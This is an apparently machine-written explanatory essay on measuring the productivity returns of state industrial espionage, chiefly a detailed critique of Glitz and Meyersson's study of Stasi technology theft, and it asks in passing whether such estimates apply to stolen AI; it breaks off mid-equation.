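# The productivity returns of state industrial espionage, and whether the estimates carry over to stolen AI

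## What counts as a return to espionage, and why it is hard to measure

State industrial espionage is the covert acquisition of firms' technical or commercial secrets by or for a government. It dates back to at least the sixth century, when two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China and the Byzantine Empire built one of its most profitable trades on them. Around 1800, American agents toured Britain looking for machines and for workers who could run them. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) begins with both stories, then analyzes technology theft by the Stasi, the East German secret police. Glitz and Meyersson believe it is the first econometric study of industrial espionage from the thief's side.

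Some authors use "industrial espionage" only for companies spying on each other and call spying by states "economic espionage". US law makes a similar distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), stealing a trade secret is one crime, and stealing it to benefit a foreign power is another. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

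The targets now include artificial intelligence. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) cited Linwei Ding, a Google engineer found guilty of stealing over two thousand pages of trade secrets, including designs for Google's AI chips. Nobody appears to have published an econometric estimate of what a government gains from a stolen AI model or stolen training methods, so anyone who wants a figure has to borrow one from older industries. Whether that is reasonable depends first on what the older figures measure, and the most quoted ones do not measure what governments gain.

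### The thief's gain, the victim's loss and the net effect

People who talk about the cost or value of espionage may mean what the thief gains, what the victim loses, or what the world as a whole gains or loses. These can differ in size and even in sign. Take an invented company that earns 50 million euros a year from a coating that makes turbine blades last longer. A foreign ministry steals the recipe and hands it to a state factory. What follows depends on the factory and its market (figures in millions of euros a year):

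| What happens | Thief's gain | Victim's loss | Effect on everyone else | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed market: the factory supplies only its own country, where the company never sold | 20 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Export rivalry: the factory undercuts the company abroad | 15 | 30 | +20 (cheaper blades) | +5 |
| Export rivalry, and the company cancels its next coating | 15 | 30 | −5 (cheaper blades, but no new coating) | −20 |
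| Useless recipe: the factory cannot make the coating stick, and the company pays for an investigation | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

Cold War Germany resembled the closed market. East and West German firms hardly competed. In *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021) conclude that the stolen knowledge raised living standards in the East with little or no loss to the West. They also doubt that the spying met the narrow legal definition of trade secret theft, which requires a loss to the owner.

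The cancelled coating is the case that worries people who think about innovation. *Net Losses*, a 2014 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the security firm McAfee, describes cybercrime as a tax on innovation because it lowers the return inventors and investors can expect. Some evidence supports this. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) found that world exports fell by about 10 percent in industries where spies had targeted American firms, though exports are a rough measure of welfare.

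A victim's loss can also be smaller than the value of the secret. Searle and Vivian (2021) point out in *Surprisingly Small* that thieves may keep a stolen secret to themselves for competitive use, so the owner faces one new rival instead of many. The loss can include money that no thief receives, such as a firm's spending on defence. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues count direct costs, indirect costs and the cost of defence separately.

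The *return* to espionage is the thief's gain, weighed against what it spent on spies and against any research of its own that the copying displaced, an effect economists call crowding out.

A stolen recipe can be useless if the recipient lacks absorptive capacity, which is the skills, equipment and experience to put outside knowledge to use. Processes usually depend in part on tacit knowledge, the undocumented knowledge held by people and teams. That is why the American agents in Britain wanted workers as well as machines. Consistent with this, *Net Losses* predicts that victims' losses will grow as the acquiring countries get better at making competing goods.

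Ciuriak and Ptashkina cite absorptive capacity when they warn against scaling up the East German result. East Germany had inherited German industrial know-how but worked in very different technological circumstances from West Germany, and few pairs of countries are like this. Ciuriak and Ptashkina treat the gains from Stasi espionage as an upper limit on what espionage is likely to bring elsewhere. That is plausible for most poor countries, but they base it on one unusual pair and do not test it on others.

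### Productivity as a yardstick

Profits are a poor guide to a thief's gain in a planned economy, and output can rise simply because a government poured money into an industry. Glitz and Meyersson therefore use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain, as a proxy for technology. The standard formula is

Y = A × K^0.33 × L^0.67

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is the number of workers and A is TFP. The exponent 0.33 is the capital share: 1 percent more capital raises output by about 0.33 percent. Dividing by the number of workers and taking natural logarithms gives

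ln A = ln(Y/L) − 0.33 × ln(K/L)

Suppose each worker in the leading country produces 60,000 euros a year with 150,000 euros of capital, and each worker in the follower's matching industry produces 20,000 with 50,000. Both ratios are 3, and ln 3 is 1.099, so the TFP gap is 1.099 − 0.33 × 1.099, or 0.736 log points. Only small gaps in log points approximate percentages (0.05 is about 5 percent). A gap of 0.736 means that the leader produces 2.09 times as much from the same inputs.

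Suppose the follower now steals a process and raises output per worker to 22,000 euros, a rise of 0.095 log points. If capital per worker grew from 50,000 to 60,000 euros over the same years, the extra machines account for 0.060 of that rise, and TFP rose by only 0.035. Someone who looked at output alone would credit the theft with nearly three times the actual gain in TFP.

The correction can also go too far. If the stolen blueprint was the reason for buying the machines, part of the gain is counted in K and left out of TFP. TFP is a leftover, so it also includes the effects of better management, longer hours and badly measured prices. And 0.33 corresponds to capital's share of income only in a competitive market, which East Germany did not have. Such errors distort the level of TFP more than its change between periods, which is a good reason to study changes.

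### A higher level or faster growth

A theft can raise an industry's productivity once, which is a level effect, or make its productivity grow faster, which is a growth effect. Suppose productivity grows by 2 percent a year, and a stolen process lifts it by 5 percent once. The industry will be 5 percent ahead of where it would otherwise have been, both ten and forty years later. If the theft instead teaches the industry's engineers to improve faster, so that growth rises to 2.5 percent a year, the industry will also be 5 percent ahead after ten years, but about 22 percent ahead after forty. A study that covers only a few years after each theft will struggle to tell the two effects apart.

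If the leading country's productivity grows by 3 percent a year and the follower's by 2, a one-off gain of 5 percent from theft narrows the gap for about five years, after which it is as wide as before. The follower is still better off than without the theft, but has to steal again to hold its position. A steady flow of thefts can look like faster growth while it lasts. If the thefts crowd out the follower's own research, growth may be slower once they stop.

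The distinction also matters for victims. In *Cyber-enabled Competitive Data Theft*, Friedman, Mack-Crane and Hammond treat the problem for the United States as reduced growth, whereas most estimates are attempts to price the stolen assets.

### What gets in the way

Nobody has a full list of thefts, because both the act and the property are secret, courts seal some cases, firms never disclose others, and some thefts go unnoticed. Glennon, Gross and Sheer (2021), who give these reasons in *The Effects of Foreign IP Theft on U.S. Firms and Innovation*, counted 243 American cases from 1996 to 2020. Searle and Vivian searched federal criminal courts over the same years and found 214. Kao and Tadepalli looked for foreign espionage in a wider range of sources and found 164 incidents from 1995 to 2024.

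Gaps in the record of thefts bias results in both directions. If a study counts robbed firms as untouched, its comparison understates the harm. It overstates the harm of a typical theft if only the biggest ones come to light. Kao and Tadepalli say that the average theft may look very different from those they can observe.

It is even harder to find out who benefited, and without a known recipient, researchers have no productivity data in which to look for a gain. Kao and Tadepalli could tie only 27 of their cases to a suspect company with public accounts. Many thieves meant to found a start-up or supply a small firm, and others worked for universities or government agencies, which could have passed the secrets on to anyone. Prosecutors face the same problem. Coleman (2014), then head of counterintelligence at the FBI, told the Senate that the greatest challenge in these cases is often proving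 that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government, and counted ten convictions for economic espionage since 1996.

Targeting also makes the return hard to measure, because spies do not pick industries at random. A government may send them where its own industry is falling behind, which makes theft look ineffective, or where it is already catching up, which makes theft look highly effective. Lyons, for example, told the Senate that hackers linked to the Chinese military had spent nearly a decade inside the Canadian company Nortel, and that China's Huawei rose from a marginal player to a global leader during "that exact period". The theft may well have helped, but the timing alone is not enough to separate its effect from that of Huawei's own research, or of the slump in telecoms spending after 2000 that hurt Nortel anyway.

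Legal technology transfer makes the returns to espionage even harder to measure. A country that steals designs usually also buys licences, hosts foreign factories, forms joint ventures and hires engineers from abroad, often in the same industries and years. Kao and Tadepalli exclude technology that foreign firms handed over as a condition of doing business in China from their list of thefts, but China still received that knowledge. East Germany is a simpler case because Western embargoes and the Cold War had closed most of the legal channels.

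### How the statistics help

A panel regression uses data on many industries over many years to test whether an industry's productivity gap narrowed more than usual after it received more stolen information than usual. Because each industry is compared with itself, permanent differences between industries drop out, as do shocks that hit all industries in the same year. Where data exist, the researcher can also control for research spending or trade to account for some of the legal transfer of technology. Changes over time in which industries are targeted can still bias the estimate.

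An instrumental variable is meant to address that remaining problem. The researcher looks for a source of variation in espionage that is unrelated to the industry's prospects and should affect productivity only through the information stolen, such as an informant who stops reporting because of illness. An informant's silence doesn't qualify if the spymasters withdrew the informant because they had given up on the industry, and the data rarely show why the reports stopped.

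Difference-in-differences compares changes in two groups. If a robbed firm's revenue falls from 100 to 90 while similar firms go from 100 to 105, the estimated effect is −15, while a simple before-and-after comparison would give −10. The method assumes that both groups' revenue would have changed by the same amount without the theft.

An event study aligns firms by the date of the theft or its announcement, then compares what happened before and after that date with what would have been expected without the event. Studies using share prices cover the days around the news, while those using company accounts cover years. If the robbed firms were already diverging from their peers before the theft, something else was probably affecting them.

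A placebo test runs the same analysis on cases where no effect should exist, such as failed thefts. David Lee, a technical director at the American paint maker Valspar, downloaded secret formulas to take to a new job in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. If firms like Valspar decline as much as firms that lost their secrets, then the decline is associated with being a target rather than caused by the theft. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that the test has a weakness, because a firm with sloppy security may be both easier to rob and worse run.

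These methods make a comparison fairer. They cannot supply the thefts that nobody detected or the recipients that nobody identified.

### Where the headline numbers come from

Most public debate relies on national totals instead. Glitz and Meyersson quote a 2013 FBI estimate that industrial espionage costs the US economy around 19 billion dollars a year. In June 2012 the FBI (2012) had told a House subcommittee that economic espionage losses in its *pending case load* for the fiscal year came to more than 13 billion dollars, which seems to be a sum over open investigations. Mueller, the bureau's director, gave senators the same figure as the cost of economic espionage cases to the American economy in a year. The 19 billion may be the same tally a year later, but its derivation is unclear.

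A total across cases depends on how each victim values its secret. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which coordinated US counterintelligence, described two common methods. Some firms add up what the stolen information cost to develop, which ignores lost future sales. Civil courts estimate lost profits or a reasonable royalty, which requires guesses about market share. Neither method accounts for what the thief did with the material. The office's own example of damage to one company was Valspar, whose formulas press reports valued at 20 million dollars, but that theft failed and the thief gained nothing.

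The same office found academic estimates of annual losses ranging from $2 billion to $400 billion or more, a range it called so wide "as to be meaningless". The $400 billion figure is about equal to total United States spending on research and development in 2008. Three years later, Coleman cited the office for an estimate of losses in the "tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars".

The other figure that turns up everywhere is 1 to 3 percent of GDP. Passman (2014) presented it to the Senate as head of CREATe, a nonprofit that helps companies protect their intellectual property and had produced it with the accounting firm PwC. Their report says plainly that nobody can measure trade secret theft directly, and so it looks at other things that are illegal and hard to count:

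| Proxy | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Occupational fraud | 5% of world GDP |
| Illicit financial flows | 3.7% of the GDP of 55 developing countries |
| US tax evasion | 3.25% of US GDP |
| Corruption | 2.9% of world GDP |
| Black markets | 2.5% of world GDP |
| US narcotics trafficking | 1.4% of US GDP |
| Software piracy | 0.1% of world GDP |

The report adds US research spending, at 2.7 percent of GDP, and states that most of the measures cluster between 1 and 3 percent, but only four of the eight do, including three of the seven illicit ones. None of the measures is based on a count of stolen secrets. Even if the 1 to 3 percent figure were accurate, it would cover losses to all thieves, including domestic competitors and disgruntled employees, and it would be the same if no foreign factory had ever managed to use a stolen document. Searle and Vivian still opened with the figure in 2021.

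Ciuriak and Ptashkina criticize the method. The only similarity they can find between trade secret theft and the listed crimes is that all are illegal. If CREATe's low estimate of 180 billion dollars a year were right, American courts would be awarding victims about 0.06 percent of their losses, and it is hard to believe that profit-seeking firms would leave the rest unclaimed. Their own proxy is retail "shrinkage", the 1.62 percent of stock that American shops lose to shoplifters, staff and suppliers. Applying that rate to the 128.75 billion dollars that foreigners paid to use American intellectual property in 2019 gives about 2 billion dollars a year. This estimate also rests on an analogy, and it is roughly a ninetieth of CREATe's low estimate.

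## The Stasi files matched to industry productivity

The Stasi left a dated list of the information its spies delivered, with a known recipient, which researchers of espionage usually lack. Glitz and Meyersson matched that list to the productivity of East and West German industries. They circulated a first draft in December 2016 and a working paper in June 2017, then published the final article in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. The main estimate barely changed between versions. However, the 2020 online appendix includes stricter significance tests than the 2017 paper, and these weaken the case that the spying caused the productivity gains.

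### The list of deliveries

The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch had a Sector for Science and Technology, with about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988. Its informants in the West were mostly engineers and scientists, often mid-ranking. When material arrived, an evaluator entered the date, the informant's registration number and code name, and keywords into a database called SIRA. The Stasi then passed the material to state firms and research institutes that might use it.

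The scientific and technical part of SIRA survived the regime's collapse by luck. It lists 2,968 informants and 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. Deliveries fell for most of the 1970s, rose again from 1979 and peaked at 15,658 items in 1988. Half of the informants delivered four items or fewer. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and supplied 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989.

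Glitz and Meyersson linked the items to industries using the 2,000 most common of the 143,005 keywords, which make up 64 percent of all keyword entries. They assigned 55 percent of these keywords to one or more of 16 industries. An item counts towards an industry if at least one of its keywords was assigned to it. In one example from their 2020 appendix, an item with keywords such as electrochemistry, microelectronics and crystal growing counts once for chemicals and once for electronics. Another item, on a bucket-wheel excavator for open-pit mines, counts for no industry because its keywords are too rare or too vague, even though mining is one of the 16.

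About a fifth of the items drop out this way. Of the 151,627 that remain, 100,279 concern computers and electronics, 33,409 chemicals and 23,485 energy and water supply. "Military technology" is the second most common keyword in the files, but the armed forces are not one of the 16 industries, so the study leaves out most of the theft's military value. It also counts every item equally, even though a few highly rated ones account for most of the measured gain.

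### The East German accounts

East Germany kept its national accounts by a different system from West Germany's, in a currency with no meaningful exchange rate, and its statistical office answered to the ruling party. The study therefore relies on data from Gerhard Heske, who reconstructed output, employment and investment for the 16 industries in both countries from primary records and confidential internal documents. Heske converted East German marks using the many goods priced in East German marks before the monetary union of 1 July 1990 and in Deutsche Marks after it. The results are in euros at 1995 prices.

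Heske's series contain investment but not the stock of machines and buildings, which the TFP formula needs. Glitz and Meyersson built up the stock year by year from 1950, assuming that 6 percent of it wears out annually:

K this year = investment this year + 0.94 × K last year

An industry with capital of 100 million euros that invests 10 million thus has 104 million a year later. With a capital share of 0.33, the average TFP gap between West and East was 1.033 log points, so West German industries produced about 2.8 times as much from the same inputs. West Germany led in most industries throughout, but not in energy and water supply.

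### The equation

The main equation explains how the gap in an industry changes over three years. In slightly simplified notation it is

G(j, t+3) − G(j, t) = ρ × S(j, t) / Y(j, t) + η × P(j, t) − θ × G(j, t) + λ(j) + π(t) + ε(j, t)

where j is the industry and t the year.

- G is the West-East TFP gap in log points. If the left side is negative, East Germany is catching up.
- S is the number of items on the industry that the Stasi received over the previous three years, and Y is the industry's East German output in millions of euros. The coefficient ρ is what the study sets out to estimate.
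- P is the patent gap: West German patent applications per million euros of output, minus the East German figure. It stands in for research, because no consistent data on research spending by industry exist for the two countries.
- G(j, t) on the right is the gap at the start. Followers can often grow faster because they have more to copy by any means, and θ measures how quickly wide gaps tend to close.
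- λ(j) is a constant for each industry. It absorbs any steady tendency of that industry's gap to widen or narrow.
- π(t) is a constant for each year, which absorbs events common to all industries.
- ε is everything else.

Because G is a difference between the two countries, technical advances that raised productivity equally in both also drop out.

The division by output comes from the underlying model, in which output depends on a stock of stolen knowledge. If one more item raises annual output by r million euros, then S items raise it by r × S million, a proportional rise of r × S / Y. So the size of ρ is the value of one item in millions of euros of output a year. The derivation assumes that stolen knowledge hardly loses value over time, which is doubtful for computers.

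### The main estimate

In the 2017 working paper, ρ is −0.049. Deliveries averaged 1.5 items per million euros of output, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so an increase of one standard deviation changes the gap by

1.4 × (−0.049) = −0.069

Glitz and Meyersson call this 6.9 percentage points, but it is 0.069 log points. At the average gap of 1.033 log points, it would reduce the ratio of West German to East German productivity from 2.81 to 2.62. In their December 2016 draft, the same calculation gave 6.6 points. The 2020 appendix gives a coefficient of −0.052 when the capital share differs by country and industry, which implies 7.3 points.

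Taken literally, a coefficient of −0.049 also means that each additional item was worth about 49,000 euros of output a year. That figure is an average over documents that varied widely, so it would be a mistake to use it to value any single theft.

The figure of 6.9 points makes the effect of a typical change in spying look bigger than it was. Most of the standard deviation of 1.4 comes from permanent differences between industries, such as electronics receiving 5.3 items per million euros of output and food 0.2. The constants λ(j) remove those differences, so the estimate comes from changes within each industry. The industry figures in the 2020 appendix give a standard deviation over time that ranges from 0.02 in food to 0.98 in rubber and plastics, and is about 0.4 when pooled across all 16 industries. A change of 0.4 corresponds to about 2 points over three years.

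### How sure the estimate is

The 240 observations, 15 for each of 16 industries, are far from independent. Neighbouring three-year periods overlap by two years, and whatever affects an industry in one period probably still affects it in the next. Glitz and Meyersson therefore treat each industry as a cluster, which allows for any pattern of correlation within it. With as few as 16 clusters, however, the usual formula for clustered standard errors tends to make results look more certain than they are.

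To correct for this, they use a wild cluster bootstrap. They first fit the equation assuming that spying had no effect and keep the residuals, the part of each change in the gap that the equation leaves unexplained. For each industry, they then randomly either flip the signs of all its residuals or leave them unchanged. They build an artificial dataset from the results and estimate the equation again. They repeat this about a thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that give a result at least as extreme as the real one, so a low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such an estimate.

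With only the industry and year constants, the 2017 estimate is −0.039 (p = 0.068). Adding the patent gap gives −0.046 (p = 0.042), and adding the initial gap gives the preferred −0.049 (p = 0.010). The 2020 appendix of Glitz and Meyersson reports the same coefficient and standard error for the preferred calculation, but a p-value of 0.027. The bootstrap itself must have changed, since redoing a thousand random draws would not normally move the p-value that much. The result remains significant at the 5 percent level.

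The following checks each change one thing. The p-values, in brackets, come from the bootstrap.

| Check | Concern | 2017 working paper | 2020 appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital shares differ by country and industry | The TFP formula fits East Germany badly | – | −0.052 (0.011) |
| Electronics left out | One favoured industry drives the result | −0.043 (0.060) | – |
| Separate time trend for each industry | Some industries were speeding up anyway | −0.043 (0.008) | – |
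| Import gap added | Trade brought the technology | −0.047 (0.014) | – |
| Items assigned by machine learning | The keyword list misses or misplaces items | −0.046 (0.044) | – |
| Items split between industries | Items on several industries count in full for each | −0.086 (0.003) | – |
| Periods that do not overlap | The same years count repeatedly | – | −0.053 (0.050) |
| One-year periods | Three years is an arbitrary choice | −0.031 | −0.032 (0.110) |
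| Five-year periods | Three years is an arbitrary choice | – | −0.034 (0.301) |

The result without electronics is the most reassuring, because electronics accounts for two-thirds of the items and the East German leadership invested heavily in it. Excluding it hardly changes the coefficient, although the estimate is less certain. The machine-learning check is weaker evidence. Glitz and Meyersson trained a classifier on 1,000 items they had sorted by hand, but it put only 71 percent of the items it had not seen in the right industry, so they kept the keyword method. If the sorting errors are random, the estimates understate the effect of spying.

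The assumptions used to calculate TFP make little difference to the estimate. In the 2020 appendix, 20 combinations of capital shares and depreciation rates give estimates between −0.042 and −0.054, with p-values from 0.009 to 0.072. Output per worker, which needs no such assumptions, gives a less certain estimate of −0.039 in both the 2017 and 2020 versions, with p-values of 0.116 and 0.125 respectively. The TFP and output-per-worker estimates differ because East German capital per worker grew more slowly, relative to West Germany's, in industries with more spying. About a fifth of the TFP estimate therefore comes from the correction for capital and depends on how well Heske's investment figures measure capital.

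The estimate is more sensitive to how the spying is measured. When the number of items is divided by output, a bad year for an industry, or statistics that understate its output, will raise its items per million euros. If output then recovers, the gap narrows and the spying appears to have worked. Estimates in the 2020 appendix partly address this problem. With output from three years earlier as the divisor, the estimate is −0.041 (p-value 0.012), and with output in 1970 it is −0.024 (0.037). But when Glitz and Meyersson divide by the number of workers instead, they get −0.017 with a p-value of 0.478. The plain number of items and its logarithm also give negative but insignificant estimates. Dividing by output follows from the model, so these versions do not refute it, but a reader who doubts the model has less reason to believe the result.

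### Did the spying follow the growth?

None of these checks deals fully with how the Stasi chose its targets. If West German engineers did well for a few years, the gap would widen and there would be more to steal, so spying would look less useful than it was. The estimate would also be too low if the Stasi favoured industries that were falling behind, and too high if it favoured those that were about to catch up anyway.

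That last possibility is the most damaging, and it is plausible because East German firms seem to have sent the Stasi wish lists regularly. A firm about to launch a new product, with money and engineers already assigned to it, had good reason to request Western designs. Its productivity might have risen even without them.

Glitz and Meyersson try to get around this with two instrumental variables, both of which use the fact that informants could not easily change industries. Most had technical training and a long-term career at one Western company, so the Stasi shifted its effort between industries mainly by recruiting new informants.

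The first instrument uses only informants who were already active in 1970. It takes each informant's share of that year's information, broken down by industry, and multiplies it by the total that all the 1970 informants delivered in each later year. If an informant supplied 2 percent of the material in 1970, half of it on chemicals, the predicted deliveries on chemicals include 1 percent of each later year's total. The prediction leaves out informants whom the Stasi recruited later to suit new priorities. It correlates strongly with actual deliveries, and the 2017 estimate based on it is −0.066. The weak point is that a government that placed informants in an industry in 1970 may already have had plans for that industry in the 1980s.

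The second instrument uses informants who stopped reporting. If someone who usually supplied 30 items a year on machine building stopped, that industry should have received less information in the following years. Glitz and Meyersson count only informants who had averaged at least 20 items a year in an industry, since the Stasi is unlikely to have dropped such people by choice. The 2017 estimate using this instrument is −0.121, more than twice the size of the main estimate.

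Arrests could still bias the estimate if West German counterintelligence was most active in industries that were about to advance quickly. Informants' reports would then stop just before the productivity gap widened for other reasons, making the estimate too large. Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence of such a strategy, and few informants were ever exposed.

Both instruments suggest a larger effect than the main estimate, which is what one would expect if the Stasi had mostly targeted industries that were falling behind. The 2017 paper gives only conventional standard errors for them, and by those both are clearly significant. The 2020 appendix of Glitz and Meyersson applies the bootstrap to the same calculations:

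| Instrument | Estimate, both versions | Standard error, both versions | Bootstrap p-value, 2020 appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informants active in 1970 | −0.066 | 0.025 | 0.231 |
| Informants who stopped reporting | −0.121 | 0.035 | 0.135 |

With capital shares that differ by country and industry, the two instruments give estimates of −0.072 and −0.120, neither significant at the 10 percent level (both p-values are about 0.15). The second instrument's result also depends on using three-year periods. With one-year periods its estimate is positive, at 0.102, and with five-year periods the departures no longer predict deliveries. The first instrument gives similar estimates at all three lengths, from −0.063 to −0.075, but none is significant.

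The instruments provide no evidence that the main estimate is too high, but they are too imprecise to show that the spying caused the catching-up. The 2020 p-values are a reason not to cite the 2017 paper's instruments as proof of cause and effect. Drawing conclusions from instruments with so few clusters is a research problem in its own right, and Wang and Zhang, who cite Glitz and Meyersson, published an article on it in 2024.

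### The placebo on other countries

The gap could also have narrowed because West Germany slowed down. If its industries happened to do badly after periods of heavy spying, East Germany would seem to catch up without having learned anything. But then France, Japan and other countries that received nothing from the Stasi would seem to catch up too.

In the 2017 paper, Glitz and Meyersson also ran the analysis on the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries. They used output per worker and left out patents because the data for other countries are thinner. With this method, the estimate is −0.038 for East Germany and −0.015 for the 18 countries together, which is not significant. Of the individual country estimates, only Luxembourg's is significant at the 10 percent level, and it has the opposite sign.

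This supports the study, but less strongly than the insignificant results might suggest. The estimates for the United States (−0.059), Portugal (−0.042) and Japan (−0.041) are all larger in magnitude than East Germany's, but too imprecise to be statistically significant. For the 18 countries together, the standard error of 0.022 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.03, which includes the East German estimate. The placebo makes a West German slowdown a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

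Estimating the effect for each country separately is a more direct check. When the 2017 equation is changed to let past productivity and patents matter differently in East and West, the effect on the gap shrinks to −0.033. Most of this comes from faster East German growth (0.027, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.058), while West German growth hardly changes (−0.006). This is what one would expect if East German factories were using the material but not competing with West German ones.

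### What the checks leave open

The placebo cannot detect anything that happened only in East Germany. If the government decided to modernize an industry, gave it better managers and priority for scarce materials, and told the Stasi to help, deliveries and productivity would rise together. The TFP formula accounts for new machines, the patent gap accounts for research, and the time trends account for steady acceleration, but nothing in the equation accounts for a three-year push like this. The instruments were meant to address this problem, but they are the least certain part of the study.

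Patents are also a poor proxy for research spending. Firms in a planned economy have different reasons to apply for patents than firms in a market, and much of the work of adapting a foreign design never leads to an application. In the 2017 results, the coefficient on the patent gap is positive, as expected (0.071), but it becomes −0.024 and insignificant once the equation includes the initial productivity gap. The patent variable therefore barely controls for research in the preferred version, and a burst of research that coincided with spying could still account for part of the effect.

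The East German figures are less of a problem than their reputation suggests. The authorities usually manipulated statistics when publishing them, and Heske worked from the underlying records. Glitz and Meyersson cite two earlier studies that reached a similar view of the data. The comparison removes any error that overstates an industry's output by the same proportion every year, but not one that grows with the amount of spying. Heske had to judge how much of a new product's higher value was real improvement. If stolen designs led to many nominally new products, generous judgments would look like productivity growth in the industries with the most spying. There is no evidence that this happened, but no check in the study would reveal it.

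Trade is a much weaker rival explanation than it would be in most countries, because West German industries imported about eight times as much, relative to output, as East German ones. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of the working paper from the Barcelona School of Economics, lists the Western embargo, the planned economy and changes in spying since then as reasons why the results may not apply elsewhere. It still describes the results as relevant to centralized states such as China and Russia, on the grounds that turning information into productivity may work much as it did then, though the study does not test this.

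Nobody appears to have published a replication of Glitz and Meyersson's study. Later works that cite it cover subjects such as East German innovation, migrant inventors and state-sponsored cyber espionage, and none is titled as a re-analysis. A replication would be feasible because the study's files are public as *Data and Code for: Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2022). In 2024 Hipp and colleagues published a dataset of East German patents from 1949 to 1990, which might allow a better control for the country's own research.

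## Which East German thefts paid, and how long the gains lasted

If the main estimate is right, the average stolen item added about 49,000 euros a year to East German output. But a small minority of items seem to have been worth millions each, and much of the rest may have been worth nothing.

### A few very valuable items

From 1980 the Stasi graded incoming material on a five-point scale. It graded 40.1 percent of the items in the study, and rated 66.1 percent of these average, 23.8 percent valuable, 5.8 percent low value and 2.8 percent very valuable. In their 2017 paper, Glitz and Meyersson replaced the single count of items in the main equation with a separate count for each grade. Because few items from the 1970s had a grade, they ran two versions. One used only the Stasi's grades, and the other filled in missing grades with the average grade of the informant who delivered the item,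 which raised coverage to 80.3 percent.

A negative coefficient means that the productivity gap narrowed. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Grade | Stasi's grades only | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| Very valuable | −4.012 (0.892) | −3.592 (0.725) |
| Valuable | −0.100 (0.315) | 0.106 (0.093) |
| Average | 0.123 (0.124) | 0.008 (0.030) |
| Low value | −1.324 (0.698) | −0.306 (0.087) |
| No value | −0.639 (1.571) | −0.304 (0.265) |
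| Marked "no assessment" | 1.300 (0.306) | 0.924 (0.243) |
| No grade available | −0.069 (0.022) | −0.078 (0.038) |

Taken literally, the estimate of −3.592 means that one very valuable item raised output by 3.6 million euros a year, more than 70 times the average effect. Such items made up about 1.1 percent of everything delivered (2.8 percent of 40.1 percent). Spread over all items, their contribution is roughly 0.011 × 3.592, or 0.040, which is most of the average effect of 0.049. This supports Glitz and Meyersson's reading that relatively few items produced most of the gains and that the Stasi could have done without much of the rest.

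The other rows fit that reading badly, because the effect doesn't shrink steadily from the top of the scale to the bottom, as it should if the grades measured usefulness. Low-value items have the second-largest effect, and valuable items seem to have had none. Each item marked "no assessment" appears to have reduced East German output by 924,000 euros a year, which is hard to believe, because a factory could simply have ignored it. The coefficients probably reflect something besides the content of the items, such as which industries were receiving which kind of material when their productivity changed. With seven counts and only 16 industries, some coefficients will look significant by chance, and the conventional standard errors used here tend to be too small with so few industries.

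The top grade stands out by a wide margin in both versions, so the Stasi's evaluators may well have identified the best material using subjective judgment.

That is still weaker support than two separate tests would give, because both versions rest largely on the same deliveries from the 1980s. Few informants had an average grade near the top of the scale, so filling the gaps can't have added many very valuable items.

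The grade may also reflect who received the item. In the records from 1988 on, the grade typically came about 124 days after the item arrived. That is too soon for the grade to reflect any effect on output, but long enough for an interested factory to have sent back its opinion. If well-run projects were the most enthusiastic about what they received, items graded very valuable would precede productivity growth even where good management caused much of that growth.

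High-value information also came from few people, with the top 5 percent of Stasi spies supplying around 60 to 70 percent of it. This estimate comes from unfinished work on about 8,000 spies, political as well as industrial, by the economist Milan Quentel, Glitz and a third colleague, which Quentel presented in a 2024 talk at the Hoover Institution. Spies delivered more and better material after moving to a new employer, and those recruited by another spy delivered about 30 percent more a year. Economic spies recruited as students provided worse information than those recruited later, perhaps because nobody could predict which students would end up in useful jobs.

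### Industries close to the frontier

Glitz and Meyersson also divided their observations into four groups by the size of the TFP gap at the start of each three-year period. The effect of an additional item per million euros of output was −0.388 where the gap was smallest, −0.128 and −0.065 in the next two groups, and a statistically insignificant −0.032 where it was widest. They attribute this to absorptive capacity, meaning that engineers could use a stolen design only if they were nearly level with their Western counterparts. Returns to ordinary research seem to follow the opposite pattern, since earlier studies found larger returns in industries further from the frontier.

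Absorptive capacity could explain this pattern, but so could diminishing returns. In Glitz and Meyersson's 2020 appendix, the four industries with the smallest average gaps (energy and water, coking and petroleum, mining, and food) received only about 0.2 to 0.3 items per million euros of output. The four with the widest gaps, including electronics, received 1.2 to 5.3. If factories first requested what they needed most, the first few items would be worth more than the hundredth, however skilled the engineers were.

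The difference also shrinks after accounting for the amount of spying. In the four industries nearest the frontier, deliveries typically varied by 0.02 to 0.06 items per million euros over time, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 in the four furthest away. Multiplying these figures by the coefficients gives a change in the gap of roughly 1 to 2 points in both groups, even though each item had a much larger effect near the frontier.

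"Close to the frontier" is an odd description of energy and water, where East Germany was ahead of West Germany on these figures. The result suggests that a country without the relevant industry would gain little from theft, but it is much weaker evidence about how returns change among countries that have one.

Espionage had no clearly larger effect where East German industries imported much less than their West German counterparts. Glitz and Meyersson had written in their December 2016 draft that espionage appeared particularly effective where trade and foreign investment were absent. By June 2017 they had tested this by grouping observations by the size of the import gap. The four estimated effects were −0.060, −0.073, −0.057 and −0.023, with the smallest where the gap was widest, but the differences were not statistically significant. All 16 industries were under some form of trade embargo,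 however, so these results are weak evidence about a country that trades freely.

### How long a gain lasted

Glitz and Meyersson do not report how long the gain from a theft lasted, but their 2017 equation for East German productivity implies an answer. With the terms that matter here, it is

ln A(t+3) − ln A(t) = 0.027 × S(t)/Y(t) − 0.498 × ln A(t) + other terms

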